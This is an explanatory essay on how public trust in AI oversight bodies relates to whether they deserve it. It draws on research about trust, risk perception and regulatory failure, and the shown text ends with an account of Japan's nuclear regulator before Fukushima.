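# Warranted Public Trust in AI Oversight Bodies

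## What is the difference between being trusted and deserving trust?

AI oversight bodies are organisations that test advanced AI systems, or supervise the companies that build them, on the public's behalf. There are three main kinds. At a government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, technical staff examine AI models for dangerous abilities and report what they find, but they usually have no power to stop a release. A regulator has legal powers, which may include demanding documents, setting requirements, fining companies or keeping products off the market. A third-party auditor is a private organisation, separate from the developer, that examines the developer's systems or safety practices, and the developer often pays for this work.

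The public has to rely on these bodies because it cannot do their work. Someone who wonders whether a new model could help a terrorist cannot inspect its inner workings, is not trained to test it, and cannot see results that are too dangerous to publish. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill contrasts this with daily life, where people deal with the same newsagent every morning and learn what to expect. In public life they face strangers, opaque institutions and arcane expertise, so they need indirect evidence, and audit is one way to supply it.

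A citizen who relies on experts to check an AI system must still judge those experts. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) conclude in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that these intermediaries have to be trustworthy too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. The most useful definition here comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. The last condition fits the public's position well, since the public can monitor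 very little.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, which leaves the employee with almost no risk. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't bring any. Likewise, a company may give a regulator its AI test results only to avoid a fine, and an office worker may use a chatbot only because the employer bought it. Compliance rates and user numbers are therefore poor measures of trust.

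Mayer and colleagues defined trust with two individuals at work in mind, so applying their definition to a whole public and an agency is a stretch. It is a common one, though, and Laux and colleagues start from much the same definition when they write about citizens and public institutions.

Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, summarise Mayer's account of it as ability, benevolence and integrity. O'Neill looks for honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. These lists overlap enough to give a working definition of trustworthiness as the competence, honesty and reliability that a body actually has for a given task, whatever people think of it. The task matters because an institute might be excellent at finding out whether a model can break into computer networks but poor at judging how the same model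 affects lonely teenagers.

In Mayer and colleagues' diagram of their model, trust comes from the factors of *perceived* trustworthiness and the trusting person's general propensity to trust. Actual trustworthiness affects trust only as far as people can see it.

The political theorist Russell Hardin asked what reason anyone has to be trustworthy. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust includes in its collection of definitions, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests seriously. A garage that depends on returning customers has such a reason to fix the brakes properly.

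Hardin's account is troubling when applied to auditors, because the relationship an auditor wants to continue may be the one with its client. Laux and colleagues raise this worry about "notified bodies", the independent assessors in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Developers would pay these assessors a fee and seemed free to choose among them, so an assessor that wanted repeat business would have a motive to please its clients. The result would be capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it should be independent of.

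Critics of Hardin reply that many people honor the trust of strangers they will never meet again, so moral character must explain part of trustworthiness. The objection has some force for oversight bodies, because a citizen cannot switch to a rival regulator. A regulator's honesty must therefore depend largely on professional conscience or on the courts and legislators who can hold it accountable.

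### Placing trust well

O'Neill's main complaint is that public debate focuses on trust and largely neglects trustworthiness. She argues, roughly, that nobody can obtain trust directly, because others decide whether to give it. Trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to a swindler. The sensible aim is therefore to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, and more trust in the wrong people is a loss. O'Neill describes forms of audit that encourage such trust as "not worth having".

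Speaking in March 2009, during the financial crisis, she gave Bernard Madoff as an example of misplaced trust, because supposedly canny professionals had entrusted billions to him. As an example of misplaced distrust, she cited some parents in Britain and Germany who refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for their children because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

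Opinion polls cannot separate these cases. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists to do so. The poll measured attitudes to a type of person, so it cannot help someone with a low opinion of journalists judge whether there is good reason to believe a particular one. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from trust to arguing that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says such polls have "absolutely no point" as a guide to where to place trust in complex matters. Direct evidence is also scarce, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

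That is probably too strong. In *Trust in Government Redux*, the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022) compared average trust in government with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. Across 43 open societies, where people can speak and publish fairly freely, trust rose with quality of government. The correlation was 0.56, so quality accounted for a little under a third of the variation in trust between countries. Across 35 closed societies, the correlation was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the more autocratic the society, the more trust its people expressed.

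Norris considers several explanations: people in autocracies may really prefer strong rulers, they may be afraid to answer honestly, or they may have heard only the government's side. She also found that people in closed societies tie trust to much the same qualities as people elsewhere: competence, honesty and impartiality. They seem to have a harder time finding out whether their government has these qualities. Even in an open democracy with a free press, the public may have the same difficulty judging an AI testing institute if most of its findings stay confidential.

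### Four combinations

Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) centers on two ways of misjudging whether to trust an institution. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, credulous trust means overestimating how well an institution performs, and cynical mistrust means underestimating it. A skeptic in Norris's sense can still trust an institution a great deal, but decides whether to do so by looking at its past performance and its safeguards against dishonesty.

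The public may or may not trust an institution, and the institution may or may not deserve that trust, which gives four cases. *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, by Stoker, Jennings and Norris, illustrates them with survey data from almost 60 countries. The table uses the paper's national examples and O'Neill's two cases of error.

| | Deserves trust | Does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
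| **People trust it** | Skeptical trust: the governments of Norway and Sweden | Credulous trust: Madoff's fund; the governments of Belarus and Russia |
| **People do not trust it** | Cynical mistrust: the MMR vaccine, among parents who refused it | Skeptical mistrust: the governments of Iraq, Mexico and Peru |

Stoker and colleagues use World Bank governance ratings to judge whether trust is deserved, and they expect that many countries would change category if the measure were economic growth. Here too, what counts as deserving trust depends on the task. They call the credulous category, where trust is high but undeserved, "compliant trust", which suggests a somewhat different psychology from credulity.

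The label "cynical" can also be unfair to the people in that cell. Laux and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Naomi Scheman, point out that groups that have historically faced discrimination may have good reason to doubt credentials that everyone else accepts. They may be wrong about a particular institution even if they reason well from what they know.

### Warranted trust

A person can trust a deserving institution by luck. Someone might trust a competent testing institute because its director comes across well on television. The institute deserves the trust, so nothing goes wrong. But the same person would have trusted an incompetent institute with the same director.

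*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines warranted trust by its cause. The paper is about people's trust in AI models, and it treats trust as always being trust in a "contract", a stated or unstated expectation about behaviour. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is trustworthy.

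Their example is a polished interface. Rich developers tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so a user who trusts a polished product will often be right. But if someone secretly degrades the model and leaves the interface alone, a user whose trust came from the interface will still trust the model. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

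The definition applies readily to oversight bodies. The contract might be that an institute will find dangerous abilities in a model before release and report them honestly. One test of whether the public's trust is warranted is whether it would fall if the institute replaced its best testers with novices but kept its director, logo and annual report. Warranted trust is trust that people give because the body is trustworthy and would withdraw if it were not. Such trust can be very high, provided that somebody keeps checking whether the body deserves it.

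Jacovi and Miller turn the definition into a test in which researchers measure trust in something, change how trustworthy it actually is, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This experiment is feasible with software, but researchers are not going to deliberately make a regulator less trustworthy to see how public trust responds. Those who study institutions therefore have to compare good bodies with bad ones, or follow one body as it improves or decays.

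Trust can respond to quality without being at the right level. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) takes two terms for this distinction from research on automation. Calibration means that the level of trust matches the level of trustworthiness. Resolution, which the causal test detects, means that trust changes when trustworthiness does. A public that underrates every institution by the same margin has poor calibration but excellent resolution.

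### Two publics

An invented example shows that the amount of trust and its quality can differ greatly. Two publics each have an oversight body that may be good or bad at its job.

| | Share who trust a good body | Share who trust a bad body | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Public B | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

A pollster who asks only how many people trust the body will always rank A above B. But replacing a good body with a bad one lowers trust by 5 points in A and 45 in B. By the test Jacovi and Miller propose, most of the trust in B is warranted, but hardly any in A is.

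The example also helps show how much an outsider can learn from a poll. Suppose that half of all such bodies are good, and that a randomly chosen citizen trusts a particular body. In public A, her trust raises the chance that the body is good from 50% to 80/(80+75), or about 52%. In public B, it raises the chance to 60/(60+15), or 80%. O'Neill is right about public A, where other people's trust is almost no evidence that a body is good, but in public B it is quite good evidence.

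B is not better in every respect. It refuses trust to a good body 40% of the time, twice as often as A does. Whether that matters more than A's credulity depends on how common good bodies are. Call their share *g*. The proportion of mistaken judgements is then

- in A: 0.20*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*)
- in B: 0.40*g* + 0.15(1 − *g*)

When half the bodies are good, A is wrong 47.5% of the time and B 27.5%. Their error rates are equal at *g* = 0.75. Above that, A makes fewer mistakes than B because there are few bad bodies to wrongly trust.

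This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. If trusting a bad body does five times as much harm as mistrusting a good one, A does better only when more than 15 bodies in 16 are good. If mistrusting a good body does three times as much harm as trusting a bad one, as it might with a vaccine in an epidemic, A does better whenever most bodies are good, so easy trust is sometimes the better policy.

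### Is high trust useful in itself?

Many people think that those conditions usually hold, or that trust is worth having even when they don't. ConTrust's announcement of a Norris lecture, *Trust, gullibility and skepticism*, lists scholars' claims that trust helps communities act together, eases trade and makes governments legitimate. For AI, the usual argument is that trust encourages adoption. In a 2020 policy paper that Laux and colleagues analyse, the European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use of AI, and presented regulation as a way to give citizens the confidence to adopt it. If AI is going to improve hospitals and public services, unfounded suspicion delays those improvements.

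The second argument, from compliance, is stronger, and Laux and colleagues accept it themselves. People who distrust a public institution support it less and comply with it less, and the institution then performs worse. A regulator that depends on engineers to report accidents will learn about few of them if the engineers think it is useless, which can make it as ineffective as they believed.

Laux and colleagues object to how the Commission tried to produce trust. They argue that its 2021 proposal for the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptability of risk. Under the proposal, a high-risk system had to pass an assessment before going on the market, and any remaining risk had to be "acceptable". In many cases the developer could carry out that assessment itself. "Trustworthy" therefore meant that an expert, quite possibly one paid by the developer, had judged the remaining risk to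 be acceptable.

They raise three objections to this. Deciding what risk is acceptable involves values as well as engineering, and citizens may decide differently from engineers. An assessment before sale covers only one moment, whereas trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks and by actually holding the developer to account. And the law can hardly make AI more credible unless people already trust the law and those who apply it.

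A policy that aims at trust can also increase it without making it more deserved. In studies that Laux and colleagues review, people trusted automated decisions more when they heard that a human was involved. A developer could exploit this by adding a human supervisor who has little or no effect on the outcome. Trust and adoption would rise, but the decisions would be no better. Article 1 of the final AI Act still aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, though according to *Beyond trustworthy AI* the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

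In her Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Annette Baier was wary of a "climate of trust" as a goal because trust has long coexisted with inequality, and exploitation can go unnoticed for long periods when it is "bland and friendly".

The adoption argument leaves out the quality of the oversight. Faster adoption is a benefit if the body that cleared the product did its job, but if the body missed a fault, more people will be using the product when the fault appears. The compliance argument holds up better, because a competent regulator needs cooperation and a public that withholds it does damage. But this is a reason to want trust for competent regulators, and it doesn't support raising trust in a body whose competence nobody has established.

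## Does trust in a regulator lower the risk people perceive?

Governments and companies often hope that trust will make people less afraid. If residents near a nuclear power plant trust its inspectors, they may judge the plant less dangerous and object to it less. Psychologists use the term "perceived risk" for how dangerous people think a technology is. They have studied how it relates to trust since at least the early 1990s, mostly for nuclear power, food and chemicals.

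On average, people who trust the authorities more perceive less risk, but the difference is modest and nearly disappears in some countries. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is caused by trust.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, give the example of someone going for a walk in April who listens to the weather forecast because she can't tell from a patch of blue sky whether she needs an umbrella. Her own estimate of the chance of rain then depends on whether she thinks the forecaster is able to predict it and willing to say so. They suggest that people judge nuclear power and vaccinations in the same way. People can't see radiation at all, and *Exposure to Risk and Trust in Information* points out that those who cannot detect a danger themselves have to rely on what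 others tell them.

If people use trust in place of knowledge, it should affect perceived risk most where they know least. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) tested this prediction in *Perception of Hazards*. In their study, 91 participants rated 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. For hazards that participants knew little about, trust correlated strongly with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. There was no significant correlation for hazards that participants knew well.

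Siegrist and Cvetkovich also found that participants who thought a technology was beneficial tended to think it was safe. Benefit does not imply safety, since a powerful drug can be both useful and dangerous. When they controlled for trust, the relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit became weaker, as it would if trust in the managers influenced both judgements.

This influential result came from a small sample and has not held up well. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people: students in Germany and the Netherlands, and paid online participants in the United States. They added eight hazards to the original 25 and registered their main analysis in advance. Trust again went with lower perceived risk, but the role of knowledge was reversed. One standard deviation more trust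 went with 0.18 standard deviations less perceived risk when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard, and 0.15 less when they felt they knew little. The difference is so small that in practice trust mattered about equally whatever people thought they knew.

Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive, or that people relied on authorities more in 2000, before they could look everything up online. Self-rated knowledge may also be a poor measure of independence from the authorities, because most of what a well-informed citizen knows about nuclear safety comes from engineers, inspectors and journalists, and she has to trust some of them to count it as knowledge.

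In a further, exploratory analysis, Pauer and colleagues looked at control instead. The link between trust and perceived risk was a little stronger when people felt they had too little personal control over a hazard (0.13, against 0.10 when they felt they had more). The gap was wider among hazards that people met often (0.27 against 0.20). These differences are still small, but it makes sense that trust would matter more when people lack control. An airline passenger who knows a great deal about aviation still can't service the engines, so her safety depends on mechanics and inspectors.

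Trust could lower perceived risk in two ways. A person may believe an official who says the danger is small. Or she may think the danger would be large if nobody managed it, but expect the managers to keep it under control. The second line of reasoning is not a mental shortcut, because good management does make a plant safer.

Trust can also raise the risk people perceive. Pauer and colleagues note that this may happen when authorities issue warnings. Suppose a person would rate a danger at 6 out of 10 on her own, and her final judgement is a weighted average of her rating and the official one. The more she trusts the officials, the more weight she gives their rating, so if they rate the danger above 6, more trust raises her final rating.

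| | Officials rate the danger at 2 | Officials rate the danger at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust (officials get a quarter of the weight) | 5.0 | 6.75 |
| High trust (officials get three quarters) | 3.0 | 8.25 |

Trust lowers her perceived risk in the first column and raises it in the second. Researchers who average over hazards that officials reassure people about and hazards they warn about should therefore expect a weaker correlation between trust and perceived risk than in the reassuring cases alone.

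People also cannot be guided by trust in a regulator they have never heard of. Balog-Way, Evensen and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Public Trust on Behavioural Intentions in the Pharmaceutical Sector*, surveyed 6,001 adults in six European countries about where they got advice on medicines. They left out regulators because earlier research had shown that most Europeans did not know which bodies regulate medicines. Trust in the sources they did ask about, including doctors, pharmacists, the internet and drug companies, was strongly associated with what people said they would do if they heard of a possible problem with a medicine they were taking. A regulator that few people know may still affect what people believe, but only through the doctors and journalists who pass on its findings.

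### Shared values and past performance

There are two main accounts of where trust in a hazard's managers comes from.

Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in the 1990s that trust comes mostly from shared values. A layperson cannot easily judge whether a nuclear inspector is competent, but can get a sense of whether the inspector cares about the same things. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested this on students at the University of Zürich. In their model, shared values produce trust, which raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. The model fitted the students' answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. But this was a single survey, and a good fit shows only that the answers are compatible with that causal order.

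In the other account, past performance matters. Earle, Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher combined the two in their trust, confidence and cooperation model, in which "trust" rests on shared values and "confidence" on experience or evidence that things will go as expected. Someone may be confident in a power plant because it has run for thirty years without an accident, even if she dislikes its owners. Either trust or confidence can make her willing to cooperate. Values take priority in the model because people interpret a record of performance differently depending on whether they think the organisation is on their side.

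Pauer and colleagues point out that people who think an authority is competent usually think it means well too, so the statistical differences between these two kinds of trust are marginal. Viklund (2003), in *Risk Policy*, found an exception in a survey of 347 Swedes about five organisations, including the government, the nuclear inspectorate and advertising firms. Respondents rated the advertising firms as more competent and efficient than most of the others but trusted them least. Viklund speculates that people saw the firms as skilled at working against the public interest.

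Confidence comes closer to warranted trust, because it would fall if a regulator got worse and accidents became more common. Trust based on shared values might not fall, since an incompetent regulator can still sincerely care about safety. Judging a regulator's values is still useful, because a competent regulator that sides with industry also does little to help the public.

### How strong is the link?

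In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that public conflicts over technology come largely from distrust of those who manage it, rather than from public ignorance or irrationality. Many researchers took up the idea. Viklund later reviewed the evidence and objected that some of the 15 papers Slovic had cited on the importance of trust contained hypotheses but no data.

Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, put the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3, ignoring the sign. Trust therefore accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variance in perceived risk between people. Sjöberg thinks the figure is so low because people believe there are clear limits to what science and experts know. Someone can regard a regulator as honest and competent and still worry about effects that nobody has discovered yet.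 Both the politicians and the members of the public he surveyed believed there were many such effects.

A correlation of 0.3 is not negligible, though. If trust and perceived risk both roughly follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average trust will see less risk than average, compared with about 40% of people with below-average trust. That difference would be enough to change the result of a close referendum, but not to end a controversy.

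Siegrist and his colleagues replied that Sjöberg had measured trust too generally. They expected perceived risk to be linked much more strongly to trust in the managers of a particular hazard than to beliefs about whether people are honest or politicians reliable. Viklund's main study offers a test, using surveys from 1996, around the tenth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, of roughly 250 people in the UK, 500 in Spain, 600 in France and 750 in Sweden. The general trust scale had 42 items on honesty, social harmony, politicians and corporations. The specific scale asked how far people trusted the authorities to protect them against each of 19 risks.

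| Correlation with perceived risk | UK | Sweden | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.23 | not asked |
| Trust in the authorities to protect people against risks | −0.32 | −0.23 | about 0 | −0.17 |

General trust predicted perceived risk better than specific trust in every country where Viklund could compare the two. This fits poorly with the idea that people use trust in a hazard's managers as a substitute for knowledge, since a person's opinion of her fellow citizens is a poor guide to whether a reactor is safe. Viklund suggests that the question about specific trust was too narrow because it left out companies and asked only about the authorities' ability, not their honesty. Sjöberg had found that specific trust was the better predictor, but the link was only weak to moderate.

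Nuclear power was a partial exception. In Sweden, specific trust accounted for 12% of the variation in perceived nuclear risks, but only 3% for other kinds of radiation and 2% for the remaining hazards. France showed a similar pattern, but in the UK trust mattered more for hazards unrelated to radiation. People might rely on trust for nuclear power because they know so little about it. Viklund repeated the original Siegrist and Cvetkovich analysis of knowledge and found this pattern, though it was weaker and varied by country.

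Some correlations in this field are much higher, but they may partly reflect how researchers word their questions. In the UK, trust in various authorities' competence to handle a nuclear accident explained 41% of the variation in how secure people thought British nuclear power was, but only 11% of the variation in their answers about its risks. Viklund warns that the closer two questions are in meaning, the higher the correlation will be, and the question about handling an accident overlaps with the one about security.

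Trust explained even less of the large differences between countries. Even the French and Spanish respondents with the most trust in the authorities saw more risk than the Swedish respondents with the least. Something else must account for that gap, perhaps the countries' media or their history with particular technologies.

The newer figures are in the same range. In the study by Pauer and colleagues, participants' average trust and average perceived risk correlated at −0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. Siegrist (2021), one of the main defenders of the role of trust, concludes in the critical review *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of respondents.

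### Does trust come first?

All these correlations could exist even if trust had no effect on perceived risk. Someone who dislikes genetically modified (GM) food because it seems unnatural may think it is dangerous and also distrust the agency that approved it, and both opinions may come from the dislike. Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer raised this possibility in 2002 in research on food technologies.

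A person's general attitude to a technology could produce a correlation between trust and perceived risk even if trust had no effect. If that attitude has a correlation of 0.55 with trust and −0.55 with perceived risk, then trust and perceived risk will have a correlation of 0.55 × −0.55, or about −0.30, which is the size Sjöberg reports. The same attitude could also explain why Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that the relation between risk and benefit weakened when they controlled for trust.

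Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the two explanations against each other in 2005, using three sets of British data on GM food. In one model, trust in regulation lowers perceived risk and so makes the food more acceptable. In the other, people first form an overall view of whether the food is acceptable, and their answers about trust, risk and benefit all express that view. They concluded that the second model was closer to the truth, with trust more an expression of people's acceptance of GM food than a cause of it.

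Survey data cannot settle this serious challenge, because controlling for acceptance weakens the correlation between trust and perceived risk under both explanations. For example, if trust lowers perceived risk, with a correlation of −0.30, and perceived risk lowers acceptance, with a correlation of −0.80, then holding acceptance constant shrinks the correlation between trust and perceived risk to about −0.19, even though trust is a cause. Only a correlation near zero would justify concluding that trust has no effect, and measurement error would make even that result hard to interpret.

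The main analysis in the study by Pauer and colleagues compared each person's ratings of different hazards with that person's own average. This rules out one version of the rival explanation, that the result comes merely from some people being relaxed and trusting about everything. But a person's liking for vaccines and dislike of pesticides could still produce the result, even if trust had no effect on perceived risk.

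Experiments can better test whether trust affects perceived risk. Researchers can't expose people to real dangers, so they can use invented ones. Sandman and colleagues (1993) gave participants made-up news stories about an environmental hazard and varied how the responsible organisation behaved. Participants who read about distrust and controversy thought the hazard was riskier. They could not have had an earlier attitude to an invented hazard, so the stories must have caused the difference.

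This is good evidence that news about a hazard's managers can change perceived risk. It is weaker evidence about trust itself, because a reader who learns that the neighbors are furious may reasonably suspect that the neighbors know something. Reading one story also doesn't give people time to form views as settled as those they hold about nuclear power. Siegrist's review still calls for experiments to test whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

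Real accidents provide another test when researchers happen to have questioned people beforehand. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and again afterward. Opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometers away and to new plants anywhere in the country. But the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. If a general attitude drives both trust and perceived risk, it is evidently stable.

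In Switzerland, Visschers and Siegrist measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. According to Pauer and colleagues, this earlier trust predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Because the trust came first, it was not just a by-product of people's reaction to the accident, but an older attitude to nuclear power could have shaped both.

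The Swiss study also suggests that perceived risk mattered less for public support than one might expect. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, report that the fall in acceptance of nuclear power was tied more to a fall in its perceived benefits than to a rise in its perceived risk. They connect this to the promise, prominent in Germany, that renewable energy could quickly and cheaply replace nuclear power. People saw little point in keeping a risky source of energy if a safer one was available. So even a regulator that everyone still trusted might have done little to keep nuclear power popular.

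Reactions to Fukushima also varied with each country's media coverage. In research that Bearth and Siegrist review, German and Swiss coverage emphasised what the accident meant for domestic reactors, while French and British coverage presented it more as a natural disaster. It is hard to say whether the coverage shaped opinion or followed it.

Both explanations are probably partly right. News about an organisation's conduct can change how dangerous an unfamiliar hazard seems. But where people have had decades to form a view, as with nuclear power, much of the trust they report in the regulator may reflect their opinion of the technology. That would limit what a regulator could achieve by improving, and make low trust poor evidence that the regulator is bad.

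### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic's 1993 paper is best known for the asymmetry principle, that people build trust slowly but can lose it in an instant. The evidence came from a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant, which Slovic describes in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Participants read 45 possible news events and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. They had to treat each event as if it were the only one.

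Eiser and White report a reanalysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7, in which bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunk employees damaged trust most, while creating a local board with authority to close the plant raised it most.

Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events, such as accidents and lies, are usually specific and visible, while good ones are vague. For example, it is unclear how many positive events there are in one day of safe operation. Plenty of evidence from other parts of psychology also shows that negative information affects people more than positive information.

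A reasonable person's trust would often fall faster than it rises, so this asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose that half of all plants are well run, and that in any year a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a scandal over falsified records, while a badly run plant has a 20% chance. After a scandal, the probability that the plant is well run falls from 50% to about 5%. After a year without one, it rises only to about 55%, because most badly run plants also avoid a scandal that year. After one scandal, it would take about 14 years without another to bring the probability back to 50%. Trust that tracks quality should therefore fall faster than it rises when bad news is this much more informative than good news.

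Later experiments showed that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Mathew White and Eiser told participants about six good and six bad events in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. For nuclear power, bad news had the larger effect, as in Slovic's survey. For the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. In related work on food, bad news about colorings had more effect than good news only among people who already disliked them. For vitamins, good news tended to have the larger effect. Slovic had recognized that initial trust or distrust affects how people interpret events.

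This finding is more worrying than the original one, because if people mostly accept news that agrees with what they already believe, their trust responds too little to how good the regulator is. A trusted regulator can keep its reputation through failures that should damage it, and a distrusted one gets little credit for improving. Some skepticism toward surprising news is still reasonable, since surprising reports are often wrong.

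Eiser and White also distinguish single events from policies, which cover many events. For example, "Employees are carefully selected and trained" is a policy, while an accident at another plant is an event. They sorted Slovic's items this way, then ran a new study designed for the purpose, with a scale that went only up to 3. The table gives the size of the change in trust, regardless of direction.

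| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's survey: single events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's survey: policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New study: single events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New study: policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In the new study, the asymmetry disappeared for policies. Eiser and White advise organisations that want more trust to tell people about good policies instead of individual successes. This advice has some merit, because a rule that governs every shift at a plant is more informative than one good day. But the participants in these studies assumed the policies were real. A regulator can announce a training program much more easily than it can run a good one, and people who learn this will presumably pay less attention to announcements.

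This evidence all comes from people's predictions about how they would react to imaginary news. The evidence from actual events is less dramatic. Eiser and White note that trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and 1970s, then levelled out, and that some institutions recovered. If people permanently stopped trusting an organisation after a single mistake, hardly any organisations would still be trusted.

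### When lower perceived risk is a mistake

Much of this research assumes that it is good for people to be calmer. Viklund states this assumption openly, arguing that high trust makes people more likely to accept a risky project, which is desirable *if* the project benefits society. He adds that few people would want blind trust, because experts make errors like everyone else and advanced technology in the wrong hands can have devastating consequences.

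In the earlier example, a person rates a danger at 6 and officials rate it at 2, so she ends up at 5 if she has low trust in them and at 3 if she has high trust. If the officials are right, high trust brings her closer to the truth. But if the real danger is 7, because they missed a fault or kept quiet about it, high trust doubles her error from 2 points to 4. Similarly, anyone in Japan who felt safe before 2011 because they trusted the nuclear regulator was relying on a body that had failed at its job.

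Bearth and Siegrist make a related criticism of their own field. Researchers and officials often talk about a trust "deficit", as though there were a correct amount of trust and the public had fallen short of it. This assumes that somebody knows how worried people ought to be and deserves to be trusted. Officials also shouldn't assume that worried people are simply confused. *Exposure to Risk and Trust in Information* found that, in several quite different cases, how strongly people reacted was related to the severity of the hazard.

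Lower perceived risk would do the most harm if it also made people stop asking for protection. Viklund's surveys are mildly reassuring on this point. In Sweden and Spain, general trust was almost uncorrelated with how much people wanted the authorities to reduce risks, and in the UK the correlation was only about 0.2. The four countries also differed widely in how much risk people saw but very little in how much protection they demanded. So people can apparently feel fairly safe and still want the authorities to keep working on safety. However, it takes little effort to say so in a questionnaire, and the surveys don't show whether the same people would notice if the authorities stopped.

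## What happens when trust and performance come apart?

Official inquiries can reveal what an oversight body was doing while people trusted it, because investigators can demand internal documents and question officials. Investigators found that Japan's nuclear regulator, the US aviation regulator and Britain's agriculture ministry had each performed worse than people believed. In the British scare over the MMR vaccine, many parents made the opposite mistake and distrusted sound advice.

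### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors. Three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Before the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, people in Japan widely assumed that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", according to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards. Neither the regulators nor the government challenged this assumption.

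Foreign experts had also been fairly reassuring. In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). They knew NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. But the law required the minister to put safety first, and in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) they judged NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency. They also praised its staff for being open and transparent. The team watched one plant inspection and met people from industry, but it relied heavily on interviews with officials and on documents and a self-assessment from the Japanese authorities. The IAEA described such reviews as a way for regulators to learn from each other, not as audits.

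Japan's parliament set up a commission that looked much harder. Its members and staff interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes what NISA had been doing:

- **Tsunami.** NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. NISA did not order TEPCO to do anything about it. It told the public nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them.
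- **Earthquakes.** After new guidelines came out in 2006, NISA told operators to check their plants against them. The deadline was June 2009. TEPCO decided by itself to finish in January 2016, and NISA let it. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three oldest reactors.
- **Loss of power.** NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a total blackout, then asked them to write the justification for this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, because NISA had ignored several requests.

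The commission called this "regulatory capture". It blamed NISA's place in the ministry, its lack of expertise and its secrecy.

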